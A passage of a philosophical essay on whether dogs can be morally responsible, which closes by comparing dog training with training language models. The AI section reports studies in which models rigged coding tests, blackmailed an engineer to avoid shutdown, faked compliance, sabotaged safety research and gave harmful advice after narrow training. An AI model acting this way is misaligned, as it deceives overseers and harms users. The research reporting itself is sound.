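Delon finds the distinction between attributability and accountability most promising. An act may reflect well or badly on a dog, showing it to be brave or spiteful, even though nobody is in a position to demand better of it. Making a demand presumes that the recipient can understand it. The philosopher Gary Watson calls judgements about what an act shows of someone's character "aretaic appraisals", from the Greek word for excellence.

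Watson himself denies that people can appraise animals even in this weaker sense. He thinks such appraisals concern a person's purposes, cares and commitments, and so apply only to someone who can adopt and pursue ends. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini agree. They think a vicious dog is not morally vicious, because, unlike some psychopaths, it can't intend to hurt anyone or show a lack of moral concern.

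Delon replies that chimpanzees, orcas and bottlenose dolphins do seem to hurt one another intentionally. He also finds it strange to appraise psychopaths, who grasp moral reasons but don't respond to them, but not animals that do respond to them. Watson could say that a psychopath has adopted his ends, which makes his cruelty his own in a way that a dog's is not. But people call a four-year-old generous without supposing that she has decided what to care about. If that judgement is moral, it is hard to see why a similar judgement about a dog could not be.

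Delon concludes that animals can be "apt targets of aretaic appraisal" but that people should not hold them accountable. He admits that he began the paper inclined to regard such distinctions as ad hoc. He still worries that people will go from judging an animal's character to blaming it. He also mentions a more cautious option, that animals follow norms but not moral ones.

Delon's conclusion is a mild form of the liberal horn, because it makes animals responsible in one sense, but it is also close to what Rowlands wanted. Rowlands respects the dog on the highway rather than praising it, which is very like judging its character favourably. Delon's version also covers malicious animals, since someone can think badly of an animal without resenting it. The two now disagree mostly about whether to call this responsibility.

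### Habits, beggars and where to draw the line

Anyone who keeps Rowlands's middle category needs to explain why moral subjects are not responsible. Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, looks for the explanation in habits. People do many things automatically, including kind things, and he thinks animals' moral behaviour is similar. But people are responsible for their habits, so he asks why animals are not responsible for theirs.

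Musschenga answers that people can intervene in a habit when they see that the reason for it no longer holds. In his example, John always takes the same route to work because it is the fastest he knows. If he hears of a faster one, he can decide to switch. Because he can do this, he is responsible for his route even when he takes it without thinking. Animals can also stop themselves from acting on a habit, but Musschenga doesn't think they can do so as a result of reconsidering the reason for it.

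Musschenga says the same of Rowlands's Myshkin, who acts kindly but never examines his motives. Suppose Myshkin always gives to beggars, and then learns that one of them, Pjotr, has made a small fortune by using different disguises to beg from the same people. Most people would eventually stop giving to Pjotr. Musschenga thinks Myshkin would keep giving, because the sight of a man begging would still trigger his habit.

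This does not fit Rowlands's description of Myshkin, whose unconscious moral module is as reliable as Marlow's careful judgement. A module that reliable would detect that Pjotr was rich, and Myshkin would stop pitying him. But real animals are probably less reliable than Myshkin, so Musschenga could still be right about them. Huck is a harder case for Musschenga's view, because Huck might have betrayed Jim if he had acted on his reflections. The ability to reconsider a habit explains why others can reasonably ask someone to change it, which is a matter of accountability. It does less to explain why an act reflects well on whoever did it. Schrynemakers distinguishes people from animals in much the same way as Musschenga. She thinks that animals choose freely but that only people can choose among motives and principles they have consciously considered.

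Simoneau-Gilbert objects to drawing such a line because nobody can say when a child crosses it. If moral agency requires governing oneself by universal principles, many children under nine don't qualify, since they tend to treat harming outsiders more like breaking a convention. A five-year-old who looks after her classmates would then not be acting morally. If moral agency instead requires the kind of understanding Rowlands describes, it is unclear whether a three-year-old qualifies if she can tell some moral rules from conventions but not others. These examples show that the boundary is blurred, and perhaps that some thresholds are too high. But a blurred boundary can still have clear cases on both sides, so the examples don't show that dogs are near it.

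Simoneau-Gilbert's more useful point is that a limited moral agent is responsible for fewer things, rather than less responsible for everything. She is replying to Rowlands, who supposes that if Babe, a pig that steals turnips, were a moral agent, people should punish the pig for stealing, only more leniently. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Paul Shapiro, a four-year-old is responsible for hitting his sister but not for loudly pointing out a disabled stranger, because he can't be expected to see how that could hurt. Similarly, Babe may be responsible for biting someone without provocation, but probably not for taking turnips.

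### The chops and the bite

Suppose Campbell's dog has stolen the chops and also bitten a puppy to hurt it. None of these writers discusses this case, so the table shows what their views imply about it.

| | Responsible for taking the chops? | Responsible for the bite? |
|---|---|---|
| Arpaly | No | No |
| Rowlands | No | No, though its motive may be bad |
| Musschenga | No | No, though its motive may be bad |
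| Nailer | Probably not | Probably not |
| Burgis | No | No, since animals earn praise but not blame |
| Ferrin | Only if the theft shows ill will or indifference | Possibly |
| Delon | Not accountable | Not accountable, but the bite may reflect badly on it |
| Simoneau-Gilbert | Probably not | Yes, to a limited extent |

Ferrin's entry for the chops is conditional because indifference also counts as a quality of will. A dog that comforts its master when he cries seems able to care about him, so perhaps taking his lunch shows that it didn't care enough. The natural reply is that the dog doesn't know he will miss the chops, but Strawson treats ignorance as an excuse for a single act, whereas people usually exempt dogs altogether. So Campbell's premise that the dog is not responsible for the theft probably holds on the liberal horn, but his explanation that the dog couldn't help it does not.

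If the dog is not responsible for the theft, swatting it for stealing is at best training. A master who is really furious with the dog does blame it, in the sense that he holds the theft against it, but he is making a mistake.

Whether a dog can be blamed for biting a puppy is a harder question. Simoneau-Gilbert thinks that people may sometimes be justified in blaming companion animals for hurting others, provided the animals can understand human anger and the expectations it expresses. She notes that dogs understand about thirty words on average, including "No!" and "Bad dog!", and that in one study 13 of 15 dogs enjoyed praise at least as much as food. These findings show that dogs care how people react to them, but not that a scolded dog connects the scolding with the puppy's pain. Horowitz's innocent dogs also looked guilty, which is a reason to doubt that dogs make this connection.

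She also distinguishes training from moral education, in which parents explain why an act was wrong, and thinks dogs can only be trained. But she thinks training can still involve blame, and that its main purpose, especially with a puppy, is to make the dog more attentive to what others feel. If she is right, a sharp "No!" can be blame when the dog bites and mere correction when it steals. It might improve the dog's behaviour equally in both cases, so Schlick could not tell from its effects which act the dog was to blame for.

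## Whether dogs already take part in holding others to account

Scolding a dog for biting a puppy can be blame only if the dog can take it as more than noise from an angry human. Behdadi (2021), in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, looks for that ability in how dogs treat one another. Most philosophers decide whether a creature is a moral agent by its mental capacities, especially whether it can reflect on its motives. Behdadi says instead that a moral agent is anyone who takes part in a responsibility practice, by which she means a group's shared way of expecting certain conduct, reacting when someone falls short, and answering those reactions. She argues that dogs and wolves have such a practice in their play.

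The idea develops Strawson's account of resentment and gratitude. Michael McKenna, one of the philosophers Behdadi draws on, compares blame to a conversation. An act expresses regard or disregard, the blamer replies to it, and the wrongdoer can then offer an excuse or an apology. Behdadi points out that people often do this without words. For example, someone shoved in a cafeteria queue asks for an explanation by saying "ouch" and glaring, and the person behind gives one by looking surprised and raising his open hands.

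Her definition still requires a participant to be able to recognise norms, react to breaches and respond intelligibly when others react. She counts young children as exempt because they can't yet do enough of this. Unlike reflection, these abilities are visible in behaviour, so an observer can look for them in a dog park.

### From the bow to the breach

When a dog wants to play, it bows, crouching on its forelegs with its rump in the air. According to Behdadi, dogs bow almost only to partners that are facing them. If the partner is looking elsewhere, they bark, paw or bump it first, and after bowing they pause as if waiting for a reply. Byosiere, Espinosa and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Dog and Wolf Puppies*, counted 136 bows by ten dog puppies during play. The two puppies could see each other in 135 of them, and in the other the bowing puppy barked.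 So dogs seem to direct their bows at a particular partner.

During play, stronger dogs often bite less hard than they could, and sometimes roll over and take the weaker position, which ethologists call role reversal. Behdadi thinks holding back like this would be reckless unless each dog expected the other to follow certain rules, which she suggests include something like fairness.

The evidence that dogs play fairly is poor. *Back to the Future*, a review of wolf and dog social behaviour, reports that adult dogs don't split the winning and losing positions evenly and that the dog on top in play tends to be dominant outside it. *Play Behavior in Wolves* describes a study in which a medium-sized dog played with a series of strangers. The smaller dog in a pair did not roll over more often, and dogs that rolled over were mostly avoiding a bite or trying to deliver one. *Friendship or Competition?*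 found balanced play in two litters of German shepherd puppies at seven weeks, but in only one of them at nine weeks, and two litters is a very small sample. Dogs could still have a rule against biting hard, because play can have rules even when one dog usually wins.

The breach matters most for Behdadi's argument. In her main example, a dog called Jethro bit his playmate Zeke too hard, and Zeke stopped playing for a moment. Jethro bowed, and they went on. Behdadi adopts an interpretation that owes much to the ethologist Marc Bekoff, in which Zeke paused to object to the bite, Jethro bowed to show that he hadn't meant it, and Zeke accepted the apology by playing again.

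Byosiere and colleagues tested whether bows clear up misunderstandings of this kind. If they do, the bowing puppy should have been rougher than its partner just before or just after the bow, but it wasn't. It had bitten immediately before only 21 of the 136 bows. Play had usually paused before the bow, and the partner often gave chase afterward. Some of the same researchers had found much the same in adult dogs and concluded that bows mainly restart play. Bekoff had earlier found that bows clustered around bites with a shake of the head, but his puppies were between three and seven weeks old, younger than any in the later study.

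This result is weaker evidence against the apology reading than it looks. The researchers recorded only the last thing each puppy did before the bow. Jethro bowed after Zeke had stopped, so if they had been filming Jethro, they might well have recorded the bow as following a pause rather than a bite. But an invitation to start again explains Jethro's bow just as well as an apology does. To separate the two, someone would have to compare pauses that follow a hard bite with pauses in which both dogs are merely out of breath. The test would be whether the biter bows more often after the first kind and whether its partner waits for the bow.

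Behdadi also writes that other dogs avoid or chase off a dog that repeatedly bites too hard or bows and then attacks. They are more patient with puppies, which she compares to the way people exempt small children.

She treats friendly contact after a fight as a possible sign of remorse or a request for forgiveness. In *The effect of domestication on post-conflict management*, Cafazzo, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2018) observed captive packs of wolves and dogs at a research centre in Austria. Wolves made friendly contact after 42 per cent of conflicts and in 20 per cent of comparison periods with no conflict. Dogs did so after 23 per cent of conflicts and in 27 per cent of comparison periods, and the victim kept away from its attacker after a fight. The study covered only 30 conflicts between dogs, and most of the dogs were unrelated. The one earlier study of dogs, many of which were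 related, did find reconciliation. The wolves' behaviour does not fit remorse well either, because the victim started 58 of 71 reconciliations, whereas an apology ought to come from the aggressor.

### Moral exchange or upkeep of a game

People who stop playing cards with someone who takes ten minutes over every turn are regulating a game, and they needn't think he has wronged them. Zeke may likewise have stopped because the game was no longer fun. Behdadi replies that canine play and human blame work through the same dispositions and have the same evolutionary function of keeping peace and cooperation in a group. She thinks dogs come to follow the rules of play for the rules' own sake. A dog that only feared the consequences of breaking them would cheat whenever it was safe, yet play rarely turns into fighting, even between dogs of very different sizes.

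A small dog can always walk away from play, so a large dog that likes playing has a reason to be gentle that involves neither fear nor any norm. Walking away may help keep the peace, as holding others to account does, but that does little to show that the two are the same, since fences also keep the peace without holding anyone to account.

A better reason to think that more than a game is at stake is that a rule against biting too hard also protects the playmate. If Zeke minded how Jethro had treated him, his pause would be close to an accusation. Better evidence for that would be a third dog that had not been hurt turning on Jethro, or Zeke staying wary of him at the food bowl. Behdadi reports that bystanders make friendly contact with the victims of fights, which may be consolation but isn't a complaint against the attacker.

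Some of the disagreement is about the word "moral". Adam Willows and Marcus Baynes-Rock wrote *Two Perspectives on Animal Morality* (2018) in two halves because they couldn't agree. Willows, a theologian, says that philosophers and theologians usually tie morality to reason, while anthropologists and biologists tie it to social norms. If norms are enough, dogs may qualify, but Willows warns that if any social structure is enough, ants and shrimps qualify too. Baynes-Rock, an anthropologist, thinks that people and animals who live together can come to share obligations that are properly moral. Behdadi's account can exclude shrimps, because it requires members of a moral practice to react to breaches and respond to one another's reactions. She also argues that human beings reflect less than they suppose and often misreport why they acted. But even a person who acted thoughtlessly can consider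 a criticism when someone makes it.

Herdt (2023), in *Responsible Agency*, accepts half of Behdadi's conclusion. She thinks social animals do hold one another responsible, in the sense that they assess others against shared expectations when they get angry, and that they did so long before there were responsible agents. Yeroen, a chimpanzee who was losing his position as alpha male at Arnhem Zoo, rolled screaming on the ground when females would not back him, and recovered at once if they did. Herdt finds it hard to describe this without attributing something like resentment to him. But she sees no evidence that any other animal asks whether its resentment is justified. Chimpanzees also don't seem to represent false beliefs in others, so they could hardly excuse someone for acting on one.

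### Making a claim and answering one

In a later paper, *Blame as participant anger*, Behdadi (2024) distinguishes the claimant, who blames, from the defendant, who is blamed. She argues that dogs and young children can often be claimants even where it would be unfair or pointless to treat them as defendants. Being a claimant takes more than being a moral patient. A master can wrong a dog that lies quietly in its basket, but the dog has to protest to make a claim.

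Behdadi gives two examples. In the first, three-year-old Nour cries angrily at her father because he promised her the beaters from the cake mix, then rinsed them out of habit. In the second, a visitor reaches for the head of Molly, a dog on a couch. She ducks and licks her snout. When he persists, she pins back her ears and tries to deflect his hand, then growls, and finally snaps at the air.

Behdadi distinguishes blame from frustration by how the anger ends. This is a reply to the objection that Nour and Molly are only frustrated, like people who kick a log that blocks the road without blaming it. Frustration ends when the obstacle is gone, but blame is aimed at getting acknowledgement and tends to persist until it comes. Nour stays angry if her father laughs at her, but she may calm down if he says he is sorry he forgot.

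This is a good test, and Nour does better on it than Molly. The frosting can't be put back on the beaters, so if an apology calms Nour, it does so without giving her what she wanted (though affection from her father might have calmed her too). Molly wants the visitor's hand to go away, so when he backs off, he acknowledges her complaint and gives her what she wants at the same time. In a fairer test, he would back off only because his phone rang. If Molly stayed cross with him and softened only when he lowered his head and spoke gently, that would be some evidence that she had wanted an acknowledgement.

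Behdadi adds that Molly warns the visitor several times, whereas she would simply kill a mosquito. Molly is clearly communicating with him, but a rattlesnake also communicates when it rattles, and few people think it is accusing anyone of disrespect. Warning someone and blaming them are both ways of asking them to change their behaviour. Blaming them also involves claiming that they ought to have behaved better, and that claim is hard to find in a growl.

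Another problem comes from McKenna, who thinks that blaming and answering blame draw on a single skill, as speaking and understanding a language do, so a creature that can't do one can't do the other. Behdadi grants that the underlying abilities are the same in any one individual, but denies that any two parties must therefore be equally answerable to each other. An adult can leave a tray of fresh cookies alone for half an hour far more easily than a toddler can, so it is unfair to hold them to the same standard. Similarly, a person can read a book about how dogs like to be greeted, but a dog has no such way to learn why humans object to muddy paws. Behdadi calls dogs and toddlers "claimant-heavy" participants.

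But her concession implies that if Molly can blame because she grasps what others may expect of her kind, she should also be able to answer for meeting at least some of those expectations, most plausibly to other dogs. Behdadi's later argument can therefore excuse a dog from most human blame but not from every kind.

### "Stay", described twice

Herdt thinks reactions like resentment can cross between species that live closely together, though not between predators and prey, which share no expectations. Dogs and people are the most likely case. In *Deference or sociability?*, dogs and wolves approached a human more quickly after a second conflict over food than after the first, and the researchers tentatively suggest that the animals were trying to make up with the person. The animals may instead have just wanted to be near the person who usually fed them.

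Vicki Hearne, a poet and animal trainer, went much further in *Adam's Task* (1986). Trainers often call a dog honest or brave, or say it is cheating. Hearne argued that this moral vocabulary is not sentimental, because it helps them train well. In her view, a good trainer and a dog come to make demands on each other. The trainer has to earn the right to command by being coherent and paying attention to what the dog does. The dog can use what it has learned to address the trainer, for instance by sitting without being told to.

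The alternative is to treat training as behaviour management. The trainer arranges signals and consequences so that the dog more often does what the trainer wants, and he can describe how this works without moral terms. Both descriptions can cover the same events, as in the example below, where a master puts his chops on the table, tells the dog "Stay" and leaves the room.

| What happens | As behaviour management | As Hearne might describe it |
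|---|---|---|
| He says "Stay" | He gives a signal that staying put will pay | He asks something of the dog, and takes on a duty to come back and release it |
| The dog stays | Past rewards outweigh the smell of the chops | The dog does its part |
| It gets up after ten seconds | He made the task too hard too soon, and should go back a step | The dog has let him down, and he may hold it to the command |
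| He forgets about it, and it gets up after an hour | The signal will now work less well | He has let the dog down, and has no right to correct it |

A dog's behaviour hardly shows whether it is holding its handler to account or responding to conditioning. Hearne could point out that dogs work better for handlers who treat them fairly, but conditioning also predicts that dogs will learn faster from these handlers, because they are consistent and time their rewards and corrections well. A dog that obeys one person and ignores another might be refusing someone who has forfeited the right to command, or it might equally have learned whose commands are followed by rewards or corrections.

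The descriptions differ more in what they imply the master should do. In the last row, he has reason to apologise under Hearne's description, but only to practise under behaviour management. In the third row, Hearne's description may make him harsher, because he thinks the dog has failed him, whereas under behaviour management he should look for a mistake in his own lesson. Hearne admired the trainer William Koehler, who was known for hard corrections on the leash, but someone can share her view of the master's duties without accepting those methods. Someone who uses behaviour management can also believe that he owes the dog a great deal, but if training is only management, he can't say that the dog owes him anything.

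If a master swats a dog for growling when it is told to stay while a visitor pats it, the growling may well stop without any change in how the dog feels about the visitor's hand. That is dangerous whatever the growl means. If Behdadi is right that dogs can make claims on others, the master has also punished the dog for complaining.

### Punishing an animal because it deserves it

Anyone who makes dogs fully answerable has to say what should happen when they do wrong. Eli Shupe took up this question in *Punishing Moral Animals* (2021), using retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment for what they have done. In outline, the argument is conditional:

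1. A moral agent who is to blame for a wrong deserves punishment.
2. If some animals are moral agents, some of them are sometimes to blame for wrongs.
3. So if some animals are moral agents, some of them sometimes deserve punishment.

Shupe then considers whether humans are best placed to punish dogs. This punishment would differ from training because a dog would deserve it even if it learned nothing. A retributivist would therefore have some reason to punish an old dog on the last day of its life, while Schlick would have none.

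Many readers will argue in reverse that since no dog deserves to suffer, no dog is a moral agent. They could also reject the second premise, as Burgis would, since she thinks animals can be praised but not blamed. The argument also depends on what "moral agent" means. If Jethro is a moral agent because he takes part in a practice of bowing and pausing, the responses that belong to that practice are a pause, a snub or a chase across the park, and it doesn't follow that he deserves a penalty from a human.

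European courts once imposed such penalties. Herdt describes a pig named Verray who killed a girl in the fields of Saint-Prix, in France, in 1444. The killing was recorded as murder, a word that implied premeditated malice, and the pig was executed. Such cases were common, and courts followed their usual procedures, including imprisonment and public execution. Herdt thinks that blaming someone can be a form of respect, because it treats them as able to repent and side with the good. With Verray, she says, this respect "misfired", because nothing known about pigs suggests he could have understood that killing the child was wrong. He probably took her for a threat. The court also gave him only the role of defendant, which Behdadi thinks is the one animals are least suited to.

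### What a household dog would have to do

Herdt leaves open the possibility that people may sometimes hold animals responsible. With small children, she says, adults express blame tentatively, inviting the child to take responsibility. When a toddler called Ace hits the family dog, his mother's displeasure may at first teach him only that hitting the dog displeases her, but it prepares him to see why he shouldn't do it. An owner might treat a dog in the same spirit, without assuming how much it can understand. But unlike Ace, an adult dog has already grown up, so the case for blaming it has to depend on what it can already do.

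When a dog bites a puppy and the dog's owner says "No!", the dog can take this as blame only if it connects her anger with the puppy. Most scolded dogs respond to the person scolding them by flattening their ears, looking away or coming over to make peace. A dog that took the scolding as blame would change how it treated the puppy, perhaps by approaching it gently, even if the owner had already calmed down. It would also have to do this without having been rewarded for it before, since otherwise it may only be performing another trick.

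The dog would also need some sense of when a scolding is out of place. It should react differently when its owner scolds it for another dog's bite than for its own, though it need not argue. Horowitz's innocent dogs, which looked guilty when scolded, failed something like this test. Finally, the dog should sometimes hold others to account, objecting when a third dog bites the puppy too hard, even though nobody has hurt the dog itself or interrupted its game.

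Many people would sometimes fail one of these tests, so a dog needn't pass them all every time. The first test matters most, because a dog that never connects the scolding with the puppy can still learn not to bite. In that case, its owner's anger has only corrected its behavior, even if she meant to blame it.

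## How training an AI system compares with training a dog

An owner who says "No!" to a dog biting a puppy can stop the bite and make the next one less likely. With a language model, different people usually do these two things at different times. A user who scolds the model in conversation affects only what it writes next. Its developers change what it tends to write, mostly before the user first uses it.

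### From text to rewards

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (usually a word or part of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, and training means adjusting the weights.

Developers start by having the model predict an enormous amount of existing text. The model learns grammar, facts and how all sorts of characters talk, including blackmailers. Developers next train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, then judge which of two answers is better, and developers build a separate program that imitates those judgements and can score new answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from the separate program or from an automatic check,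 such as whether code passes its tests. Companies mix these methods and add their own. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic has its model Claude criticise and revise its own answers using a long document about the values it should have.

A dog goes through nothing like the first stage. The nearest equivalent is perhaps breeding, since in both cases training has to work on tendencies that are already there. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier Claude model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in a test with a fictional scenario. They think its safety training had covered conversations but not situations in which it could act, so it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from dramatic stories. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

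### One penalised answer

Suppose a model has to write code that passes some tests, and it can either solve the problem or rig the tests. The simplest rule for reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, changes the weights after each attempt by

Δθ = ηR∇log π(a|s)

Here s is the situation, which for a language model is the text so far, and a is what the model did. π(a|s) is the probability that the model does a in situation s, θ stands for the weights, and R is the reward, which is negative for a penalty. The learning rate η scales each change to the weights. The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change that raises the probability of a. A reward moves the weights in that direction, and a penalty moves them in the opposite direction.

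In the smallest possible case, there is one weight for rigging and one for solving, and the softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

π(rig) = exp(θ_rig) / (exp(θ_rig) + exp(θ_solve))

Both weights start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The model rigs the tests, the grader notices, and R is −1. With η = 1:

- ∇log π(rig) is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for the rigging weight and −0.50 for the solving weight.
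- Multiplying by −1 lowers the rigging weight to −0.50 and raises the solving weight to 0.50.
- The probability of rigging is now 0.607 / (0.607 + 1.649), or about 0.27.

A second penalty would reduce it to about 0.08, but only if the model rigged the tests again and the grader detected the rigging again. Attempts at solving change nothing if solving earns a reward of 0.

Solving became more likely here, although nobody rewarded it, because it was the only alternative. The result can be worse with three actions. Suppose the model stops the program before the tests run with probability 0.50, copies in the expected answers with probability 0.30, and solves the problem with probability 0.20, and the grader catches only the first trick. One penalty changes these probabilities to about 0.32, 0.43 and 0.26 (rounded). Solving becomes slightly more likely, but copying gains more, because the rule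 gives most of the lost probability to whatever was already likely. So a developer, like a dog trainer, has reason to reward a good alternative as well as penalise the bad act.

The −1 penalty never appears in the text the model takes in. A program multiplies a change to the model's weights by it, so nothing in the calculation corresponds to the sting a dog feels when swatted with a newspaper. The formula leaves open whether anything in a model is like disliking a penalty.

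Even a short delay weakens the effect of a swat on a dog, but a score that arrives an hour late affects a model as much as an immediate one, because the training software keeps a record of each attempt. Long answers cause trouble for a model. When one score covers an answer of a thousand words, the training rule raises or lowers the probability of all of them, including the sensible ones in a bad answer. The words that earned the score stand out only after many attempts.

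The two kinds of learning are more alike in how they depend on surprise. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a dog learns nothing from a swat it fully expects. The plain policy gradient doesn't work this way, but many algorithms add a similar effect by comparing each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used one of these algorithms to train a model on coding problems, and the model practically stopped changing once every answer in a group earned the same reward.

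The worked example gives each action its own weight, so a penalty for rigging tests affects nothing else. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt. Changing them because of one answer about code also changes, at least slightly, how the model answers questions about cooking or history. Nobody chooses these side effects, and some have been large.

### Telling the model off

Suppose a user notices the rigged tests and tells the model that this was cheating. The complaint becomes part of the text the model uses to generate its next words, so the model will probably apologise and write a proper solution. But its weights stay the same, so if the user makes the original request in a new conversation, the model is exactly as likely to rig the tests as it was the first time.

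A dog can't start fresh the way an AI system can in a new conversation. A scolding may teach the dog little, or teach it the wrong lesson, but whatever the dog learns carries over to later situations.

Within a conversation, a user can explain much more to a model than an owner can to a dog. The user can say which test the model rigged, why that was wrong, and when a shortcut would be fine. The model will often follow all of this at once, whereas a dog would need many repetitions to learn which act was wrong and could never learn the reason or the exceptions.

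Some assistants also store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A note that this user objects to rigged tests can make the correction last, but it doesn't affect anyone else's conversations. It is more like a written reminder than a habit, because deleting it removes the effect completely. A telling-off can also change the model's weights, but more slowly, if the developers collect conversations or users' ratings and train on them. It then affects how the model answers everyone, but perhaps months later and mixed in with thousands of other examples. By then the model that rigged the tests may be out of service, in which case the correction would apply to its successor.

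When an AI model apologizes after a complaint, the apology is poor evidence that it has learned anything. Apologies usually follow such complaints in the text it was trained on, so it would probably apologize whether or not anyone then trained it further. A scolded dog's guilty look is poor evidence for much the same reason.

### Bad advice about cars

A dog's behaviour in new situations helps show what it has learned from its training. Researchers study models in much the same way, by training them on one narrow thing and testing them on others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses G(v₁, v₂) to denote how well training a model on value v₁ transfers to value v₂. A developer who penalises one kind of cheating hopes that the training transfers well to honesty in general.

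Transfer can also be harmful. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers containing undisclosed security holes. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behavior the developers did not intend, usually of a harmful kind.

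Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on wrong answers in many fields, not just on insecure code, can make a model broadly misaligned. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then gave every copy 44 unrelated prompts. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

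These models had complete bad answers to imitate, which a punished dog never has. Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a grader that gave the reasoning model o3-mini higher scores for wrong answers. The only feedback was a number, which is closer to a treat or a swat, and misalignment still spread. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

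They explain this by what the model had learned from its earlier training text. Using a tool that splits the model's internal activity into about two million patterns, they found ten that strongly influenced misalignment, including one they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the badly trained copies behave better. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the conduct. On this account, training on bad advice about cars brings out a kind of character that the model could already imitate, and that character also recommends robbing banks.

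This account doesn't explain every result. When the same team trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, the model became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more, but it did not become broadly misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some misalignment after training on nothing worse than odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says it is still unclear why narrow training has such broad effects, because supporters of each explanation have tested it on different data and models. It also cites a finding that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, whereas training on incorrect advice produces directly harmful recommendations.

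Nobody has reported anything like this in dogs. A puppy that learns to steal meat may well steal other food, but it hasn't learned about villains it could imitate.

### The same act with permission

Betley and colleagues also trained a control model to give the same insecure code, but to users who had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model showed no broad misalignment on their tests. Because the answers were identical, whether misalignment spread beyond the code must have depended on how the requests changed the meaning of those answers.

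In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. As Jose and Stastny describe the study, the models learned to reward hack, earning rewards in ways the developers hadn't intended, here by exploiting flaws in coding tasks. They then faked compliance with their training, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training instructions described the hacks as acceptable, a technique researchers call inoculation prompting, the models still hacked but did not develop the other misconduct.

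Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used 103 coding problems and altered the tests so that the model could pass only by reward hacking, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. They averaged ten measures of misconduct, including how often the model framed a colleague for breaking the law. In five training runs where the model had no permission to hack, the hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. In five more runs, they told the model that reward hacking counted as good behaviour in this case, and those models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

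This result may not hold for every model. Jose and Stastny report that a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried the same technique on other models and found no measurable benefit.

Tan and colleagues suggest how permission could have this effect. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capitals. When every training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later wrote in English if that instruction was missing, but still often used capitals. They argue that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training on Spanish answers changes the weights little to produce it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has a similar consequence for dogs. If a dog already expects a swat when its master is present, it learns a weaker association between the chops and the swat.

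An instruction only works if it describes the relevant behaviour. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that was worded much like an effective instruction but did not mention the flaw in the code, and it failed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model entirely on solutions that cheated. When the training prompts included instructions to cheat, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than when they did not. In most of their experiments, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to protect better against learning it. The technique is sensitive to wording, though. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

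Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give a reason to doubt that the model has grasped the difference between cheating and doing as it is told. They retested the models trained on insecure code for teaching purposes, adding a preamble about preparing materials for a class to the usual test questions. With the preamble, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, against almost none without it (GPT-4o hardly changed). In another experiment, they used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to stop GPT-4.1 from claiming to be Hitler after training on facts that fit his biography. This mostly worked until a later prompt resembled the instruction. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could make the model claim to be Hitler again, though a model that had understood the original instruction as permission should not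 respond to its opposite in the same way.

So part of what these models learn is tied to cues, much as some of what dogs learned about a forbidden dish was tied to the woman who had forbidden it. Dubiński and colleagues produced the same pattern without giving the model any permission. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do on a boring road trip, but it gave them 8.7 per cent of the time when the trip was a fishing trip.

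Cues also make it harder to tell whether retraining has worked. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, which reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to close to zero on ordinary questions. A small amount, about 0.4 per cent, still appeared when a prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code. Testing only ordinary questions could miss this, just as an owner who tests a dog only in the living room could be wrong about how it behaves in the kitchen.

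Jose and Stastny tried giving the explanation beforehand. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model defended reward hacking when someone argued against it, and judged its own hacks more favourably. When they then rewarded it for hacking, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Its stated view did not control what it learned from the later rewards. They suspect there were too few documents to break a link between cheating and villainy that the model had absorbed from far more text. When they used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and a particular style of moral reasoning, the later training did follow it. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have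 worked better.

### Training on reasons

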